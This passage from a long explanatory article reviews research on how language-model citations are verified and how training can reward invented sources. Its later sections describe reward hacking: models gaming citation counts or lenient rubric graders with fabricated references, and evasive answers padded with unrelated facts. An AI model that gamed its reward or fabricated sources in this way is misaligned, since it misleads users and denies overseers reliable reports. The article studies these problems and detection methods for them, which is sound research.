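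| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 |

AttrScore and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 92% of the sentences. But they made only 33 flags in total, so they would have agreed on 89% even if they had never flagged the same sentence.

Some of the disagreement comes only from differences in strictness. DeBERTa flagged four times as many sentences as AttrScore, so their agreement on flags couldn't have exceeded 0.39, and DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 sentences that AttrScore flagged. Strictness doesn't explain the result for AttrScore and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of sentences but had only five in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

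The choice of checker therefore has a large effect on any published rate of unsupported citations. On the same answers, the rate ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to between 14% and 18% with the strictest. Goo and colleagues attribute much of this increase to strict checkers rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but the error rates from SciFact can't apply directly to the agents' answers, because DeBERTa flagged at least 75% of both the good and the bad SciFact claims but only 18% of the agents' sentences.

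They also propose a way to guarantee a detection rate with an imperfect checker:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged to be unsupported, and have the checker score each one. A high score means that the checker considers the claim supported.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. To catch a share 1 − *α* of unsupported citations, use score number *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
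4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. A new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold. This works even for a poor checker, although it will also flag many good citations.

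The guarantee depends on the new citations being of the same kind as the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using passages that came from the right paper but weren't the evidence for the claim, and most of these were easy to reject. The threshold that caught 90% of them caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages were on the right topic. To catch 90% of the SciFact claims, the checker would have had to flag about 46% of the citations in the agents' answers. If a tenth of those citations were unsupported, only about a fifth of the flags would be right.

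### Where research agents introduce errors

A support check on a finished report doesn't show how an error got there. Research agents often consist of several language models that pass information along. In Nvidia's AI-Q, for example, "searchers" condense web pages, "researchers" turn the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the report. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through AI-Q and two other open-source systems by comparing what each part wrote with what it had received. They distinguished four errors:

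- hallucination, where the input doesn't support the sentence;
- reliance on uncited input, where the input supports the sentence but has no citation itself;
- uncited output, where the citations got lost;
- insufficient citations, where some of the necessary citations got lost.

They applied the method to reports on 20 research questions:

| System | Citation recall | Errors introduced by the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
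|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Low citation recall can have different causes. Most of MS-Agent's errors were lost or incomplete citations for information it had found. For example, its reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of the source document. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it. Readers can't verify the sentence in either case, but restoring the right citation would fix only the first kind of error.

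The parts that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a query together, made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. The parts often ran on different models, so summarising documents separately or together may not explain the whole gap.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on AI-Q, using 50 questions. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave it extracts from the sources in place of the researchers' notes. Each repair raised citation recall from about 64.5% to just under 70%, but with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, that gain could be due to chance. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the extracts.

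To check their method, they had people label 50 sentences. The method's labels matched the human labels for 76% of them, so the shares in the table are approximate.

### Do systems with search still invent sources?

Many people think that systems with search now invent few sources but still cite real ones for claims those sources don't contain. A benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026 is a good test of this, because they ran the same models on it with and without search. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims.

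Outside programming, they used 100 conversations per field and checked up to five claims from each answer. For each claim, their judge decided whether the reference was real and correct, and whether the source supported the claim. A claim failed if the answer to either was no. These are the results for research questions:

| Model | Claims that failed | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim |
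|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

The last column is the first percentage minus the second. It gives the share of claims that the model credited to a real source that doesn't support them.

Search cut bad references by more than three quarters for both models. Misattributed claims therefore rose from 63% to 88% of the remaining failures for GPT-5.2 and from 54% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5. As a share of all claims, though, they stayed at about 46% for GPT-5.2 and fell by half for Claude. So the common view is right about what kind of error remains, but there is no sign in the table that search turns invented sources into misattributed claims.

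Models also still invent sources. Some of the 6% to 7% of references that were bad were real works with wrong details, but Rao and colleagues classed up to 13% of one research agent's links as invented.

Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. They also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain why Claude's claims had better support. Search didn't help everywhere; on legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

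The judge was better at checking references than at checking support. On more than 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the verdicts on support. If all its mistakes about support went in the same direction, the measured rate of unsupported claims could be off by about 12 percentage points.

Medical answers show a similar pattern. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup. The tool generates questions like those on medical forums, splits each model's answer into statements and uses GPT-4 to compare them with the cited pages. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that models without web access gave valid URLs only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search invented no URLs, but nearly half of its answers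 contained at least one statement that the sources did not support.

"Nearly half" may sound worse than it is, because a single unsupported statement fails an answer. If an answer has ten statements and each has a 93% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 48% of answers will pass. The checker's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that the doctors agreed with one another less often than that, but a consensus is easier to match because it averages out individual mistakes.

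Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported it. By this definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero.

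Because the definition combines false statements with misattributed ones, these rates don't show how many citations failed for lack of support. In one example, Westlaw's tool used retrieval but still cited a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that doesn't exist. The rules are real, so a search for their name alone would have succeeded. LexisNexis's slogan could be literally true if it meant only that every link leads to a real document.

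### When a supporting source is the wrong one to cite

A source can support a claim and still be a poor choice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats a source's existence, its support for the claim and its adequacy as separate questions. For medical advice, adequacy depends on the study's design, how recent it is, which patients it covered and who published it. Adequacy is part of what I have called pertinence.

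Chaganti's experiment shows that a support score can miss differences in which sources a model cites. The model either found its own sources or received the papers that human researchers had cited on the same topic. When it saw 1,500 characters of each source, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both versions. But it cited only 40% of the researchers' papers when it searched for itself, compared with 60% when it received them. The researchers' reference list isn't the only good one, so citing fewer of their papers doesn't necessarily mean that the model chose worse sources.

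*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) records whether the cited pages support each statement and whether they are credible. By those measures, an answer could be fully supported by unreliable websites. A page passes Onweller and colleagues' relevance test if it is on the same topic as the claim, which is a much weaker requirement than pertinence.

Programs can look up some of the facts that bear on pertinence, but others need judgement:

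| Problem | What a program can look up | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | the date, and whether a newer edition exists | whether the newer edition changes the answer |
| Retracted | whether the journal has issued a notice | whether the reason affects the claim |
| Overruled | later decisions that mention the case | whether they overrule the cited point |
| Secondary | whether the passage cites another source for the claim | whether the original would be better |
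| Beside the point | the place, period or patients covered | whether they fit the user's question |

LexisNexis's tool answered a question about American abortion law using the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A checker that only compared the claim with the cited case could miss this error, because *Casey* does contain the standard. A search for later decisions would have revealed the error.

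In medicine, a program can compare the date of a cited guideline with that of the current edition. In a small test, *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cited guidelines from 2021 and 2022, while GPT-4o cited ones from 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek-R1 cited the most recent sources but invented one of its references. An old guideline can still be the right source, for example when the user asks what doctors recommended in 2021.

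Retractions are easy to look up if the notice is linked to the paper's DOI. But as Tay points out, a researcher may cite a paper that looks legitimate and is later discredited because its own references were fabricated, so a program would have to repeat the lookup. Someone would then have to read any notice it found, because a journal may retract a paper over an authorship dispute that has no bearing on its results.

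Secondary sources are harder to judge. Walters and Wilder repeat a radiology figure from other researchers, and the original would be a better source for it. A program can detect that the sentence in their paper has its own citation. But a good review, though secondary, is usually a better source than any single study for a question about what many studies have found.

Deciding whether a source is relevant takes the most judgement. Magesh and colleagues explain that retrieval programs usually look for text that resembles the question, but that text may not apply, because the law can differ between places and periods and a rule may hold only under special conditions. A program can look up which court decided a case, but a lawyer still has to decide whether that court's rule applies to the client.

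## What happens when citations are rewarded but not checked

Reading sources takes a lot of work, so a developer may simply count citations instead. A bad checker gives a misleading score in a test, and in training it also makes the model more likely to write whatever scores well.

### From a score to a different model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each answer a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring answers more likely, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with their instruction checks. A common method compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, then makes those above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

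Suppose a model is asked for five citations and rewarded for the fraction it provides, but it can recall only two relevant papers. An answer that cites those two scores 0.4, while one that adds three invented papers scores 1, so training makes invented papers more likely. The checker causes this just by giving invented papers the same credit as real ones, which any checker must do if it reads only the text and the two look alike.

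Training can also reward unchecked citations when the reward doesn't explicitly count them. Developers often train models on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. Users in *Search Arena* tended to choose answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones, so training on such choices could have a similar effect to rewarding the number of citations directly.

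The number of citations is a proxy reward here, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the developer wants. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the proxy while doing worse on the objective it stands in for. In the example, the score rises from 0.4 to 1 while the share of citations that are real falls from 100% to 40%. This can happen without the model intending it, and Naboulsi doesn't claim that models deceive anyone.

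### Comparing models before and after training

Naboulsi tested whether fake citations from existing models fit this description. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before any model answered a question. The test had 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, 100 questions called for a well-known source, 100 for an obscure one with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 for a source that doesn't exist. For this last group, he searched four databases and threw out any question whose imaginary source resembled a real one.

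He put these questions to twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from three model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had four checkpoints:

- the base model, which has only learned to predict text;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers;
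- the model after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers;
- the final release, which for the Tülu models comes after reinforcement learning.

Every checkpoint except the base model counts as post-trained. Each one answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second also asked for at least two academic citations, and the third said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs but didn't mention sources.

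This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up the citations in five databases, and a language model with web search judged the ones the program couldn't confirm. The fabrication rate is the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, so an answer without citations counts as clean. The judge was told not to grade whether a source supported the claim, so misattributed claims don't count as fabrications.

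### What a request for citations did

Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models:

| Fabrication rate, post-trained models | Question alone | Longer answer requested | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Naboulsi's later correction | 34% | 45% | 74% |
| By the registered rules | 32% | 45% | 57% |

These are estimates from a statistical model. The raw shares, with the correction, were 40%, 47% and 69%. The request for a longer answer was included because longer answers have more room for citations, including invented ones. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since asking for citations led to 28 percentage points more fabrication than asking for a longer answer, or 13 points under the registered rules. The increase appeared in all three fields.

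Some of the increase occurs simply because the answers contain more citations. If each citation independently had a 34% chance of being invented, an answer with two citations would have a 56% chance of containing an invented one. Across all twelve checkpoints, asking for citations left the share of answers with a citation at about two thirds, but raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. Asking for longer answers raised that average only to 0.97, so the longer answers control for length but not for the number of citations.

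When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in a larger set of fifteen checkpoints, the difference between how post-trained and base models responded to the request shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. He warns against reading 2.28 as the effect of the request apart from quantity, because the request changes how many citations a model gives.

When the prompt told models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% when models were given the question alone. Naboulsi reports that the prompt helped some models far more than others.

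### The base models

The three original base models rarely cited anything to begin with, and when Naboulsi asked them for citations, they mostly stopped citing altogether. The request seemed to reduce fabrication, from 9% to under 1%, but this isn't good evidence that base models are more honest.

A fourth base model, which he added later, broke the pattern. These are the raw fabrication rates:

| Base model | Question alone | Citations requested |
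|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Qwen2.5 responded like the post-trained models, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise among post-trained models was almost the same with the extra checkpoints, from 35% to 75%, so that part of the result doesn't depend on which base models he included.

### When fabrication rose, and where it didn't

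On questions about obscure sources, the fabrication rate rose from 5% in the base models to 57% in the final releases. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning, and 17 times as high both after preference training and in the final releases.

This timing doesn't fit the reward-hacking explanation well, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples and doesn't score its answers. A reward could still have played a part if someone chose the examples because they looked well sourced. Preference training may also have encouraged citation, since citations per answer rose by 53% to 75% at that stage, depending on the model family. But the study doesn't identify what any of the training stages rewarded.

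Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known sources as on obscure ones, and the small difference Naboulsi found could easily have been chance. He had predicted the steepest rise on obscure sources, where a real answer exists but the model probably can't recall it.

At first this result meant little because he had run only 12 of the 23 planned checkpoints, which gave him a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. After seeing the result, he noticed the shortfall and added three checkpoints from the original plan, under a rule he fixed before collecting their answers. That raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate now pointed slightly the other way. This is moderate evidence against the prediction.

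It is weaker evidence against reward hacking, because rewarding the number of citations might not produce the predicted pattern. If a model can recall only one suitable source but would get a higher reward for citing two, it benefits from inventing the second even when the question is easy.

### Would a naive judge prefer these answers?

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only four surface features: the number of citations, how well they fitted a standard format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the journals looked. He trained it on Tülu answers, half of them from post-trained checkpoints, and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the final release, and the preference model ranked the final release's answer higher in 86% of pairs.

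When Naboulsi kept only pairs with the same number of citations, the preference fell to 52%, close to chance. He concluded that the model rewarded quantity and that plausible-looking details added almost nothing. But 856 of the 904 remaining pairs were ties, probably mostly because neither answer cited anything, since the OLMo base model gave citations in only 5% of its answers. The final release won 38 of the other 48 pairs. The comparison shows that quantity explains most of the original 86%, but 48 pairs are too few to show that format and plausible names don't matter. Naboulsi also added this comparison only after seeing that his planned control, which allowed a difference of one citation and left a preference of 79%, was too loose.

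Another weakness of the test is that its preference model seems to have learned to tell post-trained answers from base ones, rather than to predict what people or real reward models prefer. The test therefore shows that scoring answers by their number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but not that anyone trained the models on such a score.

### How reliable the labels were

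Every fabrication rate in the study depends on the verdicts of a language model judge, which Naboulsi checked against his own labels. On a first sample of 50 citations, the pipeline with the judge agreed with him on 96%, about twice the rate of the database lookup alone. But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that called every citation real would have agreed with him that often.

A second sample of 150 citations contained more fabricated ones and was a harder test. The pipeline was correct about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for a judge that always answered "real". The pipeline found 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated were fabricated.

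This sample also exposed a problem with the registered rules, which accepted every citation that the lookup had confirmed. Naboulsi judged 8 of 20 such citations to be fabricated, so he had the judge re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations, and it classified 27% of them as fabricated. This correction is why the table above gives the rate after a request for citations as 74% in one row and 57% in the other. The 74% may be too high, because about one in five of the judge's "fabricated" verdicts in the sample were wrong. The difference between prompts is more reliable than any single rate.

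The judge also became stricter during the study. It called 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of material barely changed. When it rechecked 500 of the earlier citations, roughly one verdict in six changed. Naboulsi found no clear sign that the drift affected some prompts or training stages more than others, although one of his tests found a difference linked to how much the judge had searched, mostly in answers to the prompt that allowed uncertainty. The judge had no access to the case-law database either, so it may have accepted legal citations after finding only the case name.

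Naboulsi was the only author and the only person who labelled citations, so the study doesn't measure how often a second person would have agreed with his labels. The study includes no closed models such as GPT or Claude.

A classifier separated real citations from fabricated ones using the internal activations of a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. Naboulsi checked whether the classifier was only detecting difficult questions. On obscure and non-existent sources, it reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.530 for a classifier trained to predict difficulty. So the activations contain some information about which citations the pipeline will label as fabricated. This doesn't show that the model "knows" a citation is fake, or that training on this signal would reduce fabrication.

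### What would show that the reward is the cause

Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is ordinary instruction-following. Post-trained models follow prompts more often than base models do, so a model that can't look anything up will invent sources when someone asks for two, even if citations were never rewarded. The request for a longer answer can't rule this out, because a model that follows instructions would respond by writing more, not by citing more.

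To settle the matter, someone would have to change the reward during training, as Naboulsi says. A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Make several copies of one model after supervised fine-tuning.
2. Train them on the same questions with different rewards. One reward pays for every citation, another pays only for citations that a lookup confirms, and a third ignores citations.
3. Repeat each version several times, since training runs differ by chance.
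4. Ask all the models new questions, with and without a request for citations, and check the sources with a different checker from the one used in training.

If the models rewarded for each citation had a larger share of invented sources than the models whose reward ignored citations, the reward would be the likely cause. If the shares were equal, instruction-following would be enough to explain Naboulsi's result. The share of citations that are invented matters as well as the share of answers that contain one, because models rewarded for citations would probably give more of them.

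### Weak and strong graders in training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues changed part of the reward, though not for citations, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

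They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, and changed only the grader between runs. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, and measured how much of that credit all three newer models rejected:

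| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, training increasingly rewarded answers that the grader misjudged. The grader's scores for the model kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, it improved throughout training. A checker's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its accuracy later, because training changes the answers it has to judge.

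The weak grader gave about seven times as much wrong credit as the strong one, but both made almost the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of these mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35% it credited something the answer never said outright, and in 29% it accepted something related but different or too general. A grader could easily make similar mistakes with citations. If a criterion asked for a recent trial of a drug in children, a grader might accept a recent trial in adults, a vague mention of "recent research", or a general review of the drug.

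A better grader still didn't guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three newer models preferred the trained model's answer on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. "Contains at least five citations" is also a criterion for including something, so a grader could apply it perfectly and still reward invented sources.

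The panel is made up of language models too, so it may share some of the graders' weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### Noticing reward hacking during training

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking starts, because there is no perfect measure of quality to compare with the reward. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known flaw to the grader:

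proxy reward = ordinary score + *α*·*b*

Here *b* is 1 if an answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and 0 otherwise. The bonus size, *α*, was 0.5 in the main runs. Reward hacking has begun when the proxy reward diverges from the ordinary score and the feature becomes common in high-scoring answers.

This happened in six of eight runs with a small model, between steps 68 and 478. Features that already tended to appear in good answers took over sooner, and features the model could easily produce spread faster once they had taken hold. Wang and colleagues didn't test citations, but citations probably have both properties, because good answers often cite sources and models can easily write a reference in the right format.

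They also gave the training logs to a detection agent that couldn't see the ordinary score or the bonus. It compared early and late answers to estimate when the hacking began. With the best model, its estimate was off by 20 steps on average, in runs of hundreds of steps. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately detected nothing in three of the six runs. Comparing answers over time should help with citations too, because a steady rise from one reference to five is easy to see even though a single answer with five looks normal. A developer could also look up a small sample of references at regular intervals. If the number of citations rises while the confirmed share falls, the reward is probably encouraging invented sources.

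### Rewarding precision as well

A more direct remedy is to change the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, published in October 2026, point out that ordinary rubrics reward only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. They added precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combined the two as

*F* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

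*F* is high only if both are reasonably high, so extra content has to be useful enough to make up for any loss of precision.

On medical questions, ordinary rubric training made answers almost four times as long as the original model's, and a strong judge preferred them to the originals only 3% of the time. Adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the rubric raised that figure only to 4%. With the combined reward, answers were about 1.5 times as long as the originals, and the judge preferred them 68% of the time. Recall was slightly lower, at 32.5% compared with 35.7% for ordinary rubric training.

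Applied to citations, the same idea shows why the checker still matters. Take the model from the beginning of this section, which can recall two relevant papers when the prompt asks for five. Recall is now the number of accepted citations divided by five, and precision is the share of the answer's citations that the checker accepts:

| Reward | Two real citations | Two real and three invented |
|---|---|---|
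| Count of citations | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Count of citations that a perfect lookup confirms | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *F*, if the checker accepts every citation | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| *F*, with a perfect lookup | 0.57 | 0.40 |

If the checker accepts everything, the combined reward still favours inventing sources. Ryu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether sentences were correct, and its judgements matched stronger models' only fairly well (a correlation of 0.70). A closed-book checker would probably be a poor choice for references, because it would penalise real papers it didn't recognise.

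An imperfect lookup can be good enough, depending on the reward. Suppose it catches 80% of invented references and never flags a real one. With a reward for each confirmed citation, the three invented papers would still raise the average reward from 0.40 to 0.52. With the combined reward, the honest answer would score higher, 0.57 to 0.52, as long as the lookup caught more than about 71% of invented references.

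That margin is small, and training could eliminate it. Training rewards the invented references that get past the lookup, so the model will tend to produce more like them, and the detection rate will fall. A developer who measured that rate only before training could miss the point at which inventing sources starts to increase the model's expected reward again.

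## How scoring treats vague but honest answers

A model that can't recall a suitable source can leave the citation out or say that it doesn't remember one, instead of inventing a source. Whether training encourages such answers depends on how they score, and most citation checks have nothing to examine in an answer that names no source.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how often ChatGPT invents references and wants a source. A model without search might reply in one of these ways:

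- The precise answer. "In a 2023 test, more than half of GPT-3.5's references did not exist", with a full reference that may or may not be real.
- The vague answer. "Several studies suggest that ChatGPT often invents references."
- The admission. "In one test, more than half of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, but I do not remember the source."

The checks give these results:

| | Precise, real source | Precise, invented source | Vague | Admission |
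|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Existence check | real | fabricated | nothing to check | nothing to check |
| Support check | supported | no source to read | no source to read | no source to read |

Counting citations gives the answer with an invented source the same score as the answer with a real one, and ranks the vague answer and the admission last. Checking whether sources exist lowers the score of the answer with the invented source, but where it ranks against the vague answer and the admission depends on how the developer scores answers with no citations. If the score is the share of an answer's citations that are real, an answer with no citations gets 0/0, which is undefined, so the developer has to choose a score for it.

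If an answer that admits it can't give a source scores zero, it ties with an answer that invents one, so the model loses nothing by inventing a source. If the admission gets a perfect score, a model can get full marks by never citing anything. Naboulsi counted answers without citations as clean, which is reasonable for measuring fabrication but would be a bad reward. The developer can also leave such answers out of the average, but the average then rises if the model cites only its safest sources.

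A model's score can depend heavily on whether answers with no facts to check are counted as zero or left out. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored a model on a test where most of its answers contained no such facts. Its precision was 10.1% when they counted those answers as zero and 78.1% when they left them out.

A support check has the same problem. Citation recall is zero for the vague answer, the admission, and the answer with the invented source, though they aren't equally bad for a user. The admission warns the user that the claim still needs a source, while the invented reference may send them looking for a paper that doesn't exist.

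### Two reasons for being vague

A model can be honest when it writes "several studies suggest" without naming any. For example, it may have learned from many texts that chatbots invent references, but be unable to name any one of those texts reliably. But a model that could name a good source may write the same words because training has penalised it for bad citations, since an answer without citations can't fail a citation check.

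A checker that reads only the text can't tell whether a model that gave a vague answer could have given a more specific one. The text is the same either way, just as a citation can look the same whether or not its source exists. An admission such as "I do not remember the source" is no easier to check, because it is a claim about the model, and a model can learn to add it to every answer.

Someone with access to the model can learn more than a checker that reads only the text, by asking the model for the source in several fresh sessions and looking up whatever it names. If it keeps naming the same real paper, and the paper supports the claim, the model could have cited it. If it names a different paper each time, or an invented one, leaving the source out was the right choice.

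An answer can also combine an honest admission with evasion. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an early experiment in which they rewarded a model for accurate, detailed answers. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The model may not have known more about Wildes, but the extra facts earned it a high score for an answer that hardly addressed the question.

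### When naming a source pays

This example uses made-up scores. A model can either cite a source from memory, which has probability *p* of being real, or name no source. A citation that passes the check scores 1, one that the checker catches as fabricated scores −*c*, and an answer that names no source scores 0.

If the developer checks every citation, naming the source earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*c*

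which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, the model should name the source only if it is more than 75% likely to be real, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. With no penalty, naming a source always pays, however doubtful it is.

Checking every citation may be too expensive, so suppose that someone, whether the developer or an outside reviewer, checks a random share *q* of them and lets the rest pass. The average becomes

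*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)·*q*·*c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)·*q*·(1 + *c*)

and naming the source stops paying once *q* exceeds 1/((1 − *p*)(1 + *c*)). For a few values, that means:

| Chance that the source is real | Share to check, penalty 3 | Share to check, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 11% |
| 40% | 42% | 17% |
| 70% | 83% | 33% |

A large penalty can make up for a small number of checks. Under either penalty, a model should still cite a source that is 95% likely to be real, even if someone checks every citation.

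The calculation assumes that the model can estimate *p* correctly. An overconfident model will cite too much, at least until training corrects it. The calculation also assumes that the model can't predict which citations will be checked. If reviewers rarely look up book chapters, for example, training will favour invented book chapters. This scoring also gives a real source full credit whether or not it supports the claim, so it doesn't discourage misattribution.

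The least realistic assumption is that the checker never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it has a detection rate *D* and a false-positive rate *F*, and that a wrongly flagged source also costs *c*. A checked citation then gets flagged with probability

*p*·*F* + (1 − *p*)·*D*

and naming the source pays only if this probability, multiplied by *q*, is below 1/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3, the limit is 25%.

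Suppose the source is 90% likely to be real and the developer checks everything. GPT-5.1 working from memory, with the error rates Kim and colleagues measured, would flag the citation about 45% of the time, so the model does better to name no source. The cascade of a lookup program and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag it about 13% of the time, so the model should cite it. A heavy penalty and a poor checker together therefore suppress good citations as well as bad ones.

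### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently. Under what they call binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. However uncertain the model is, some possible answer always has some chance of being correct, so abstaining is never the best response.

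"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found binary grading in nine, including IFEval. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but its instructions may still score such an answer lower than a fair one that contains a falsehood. Even if nobody trains directly on these benchmarks, developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores affect what they release.

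*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

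*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of being right, than for open ones. Citations are like open questions, because an invented reference will almost never match a real paper. If a perfect existence check gives no penalty, a model therefore gains almost nothing by inventing a reference, though it loses nothing either. The incentive to invent is much stronger under a citation count, because every invented reference passes.

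Kalai and colleagues also have a theory of where the falsehoods come from. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that has only learned to predict text will get at least about the same share of arbitrary facts wrong as the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

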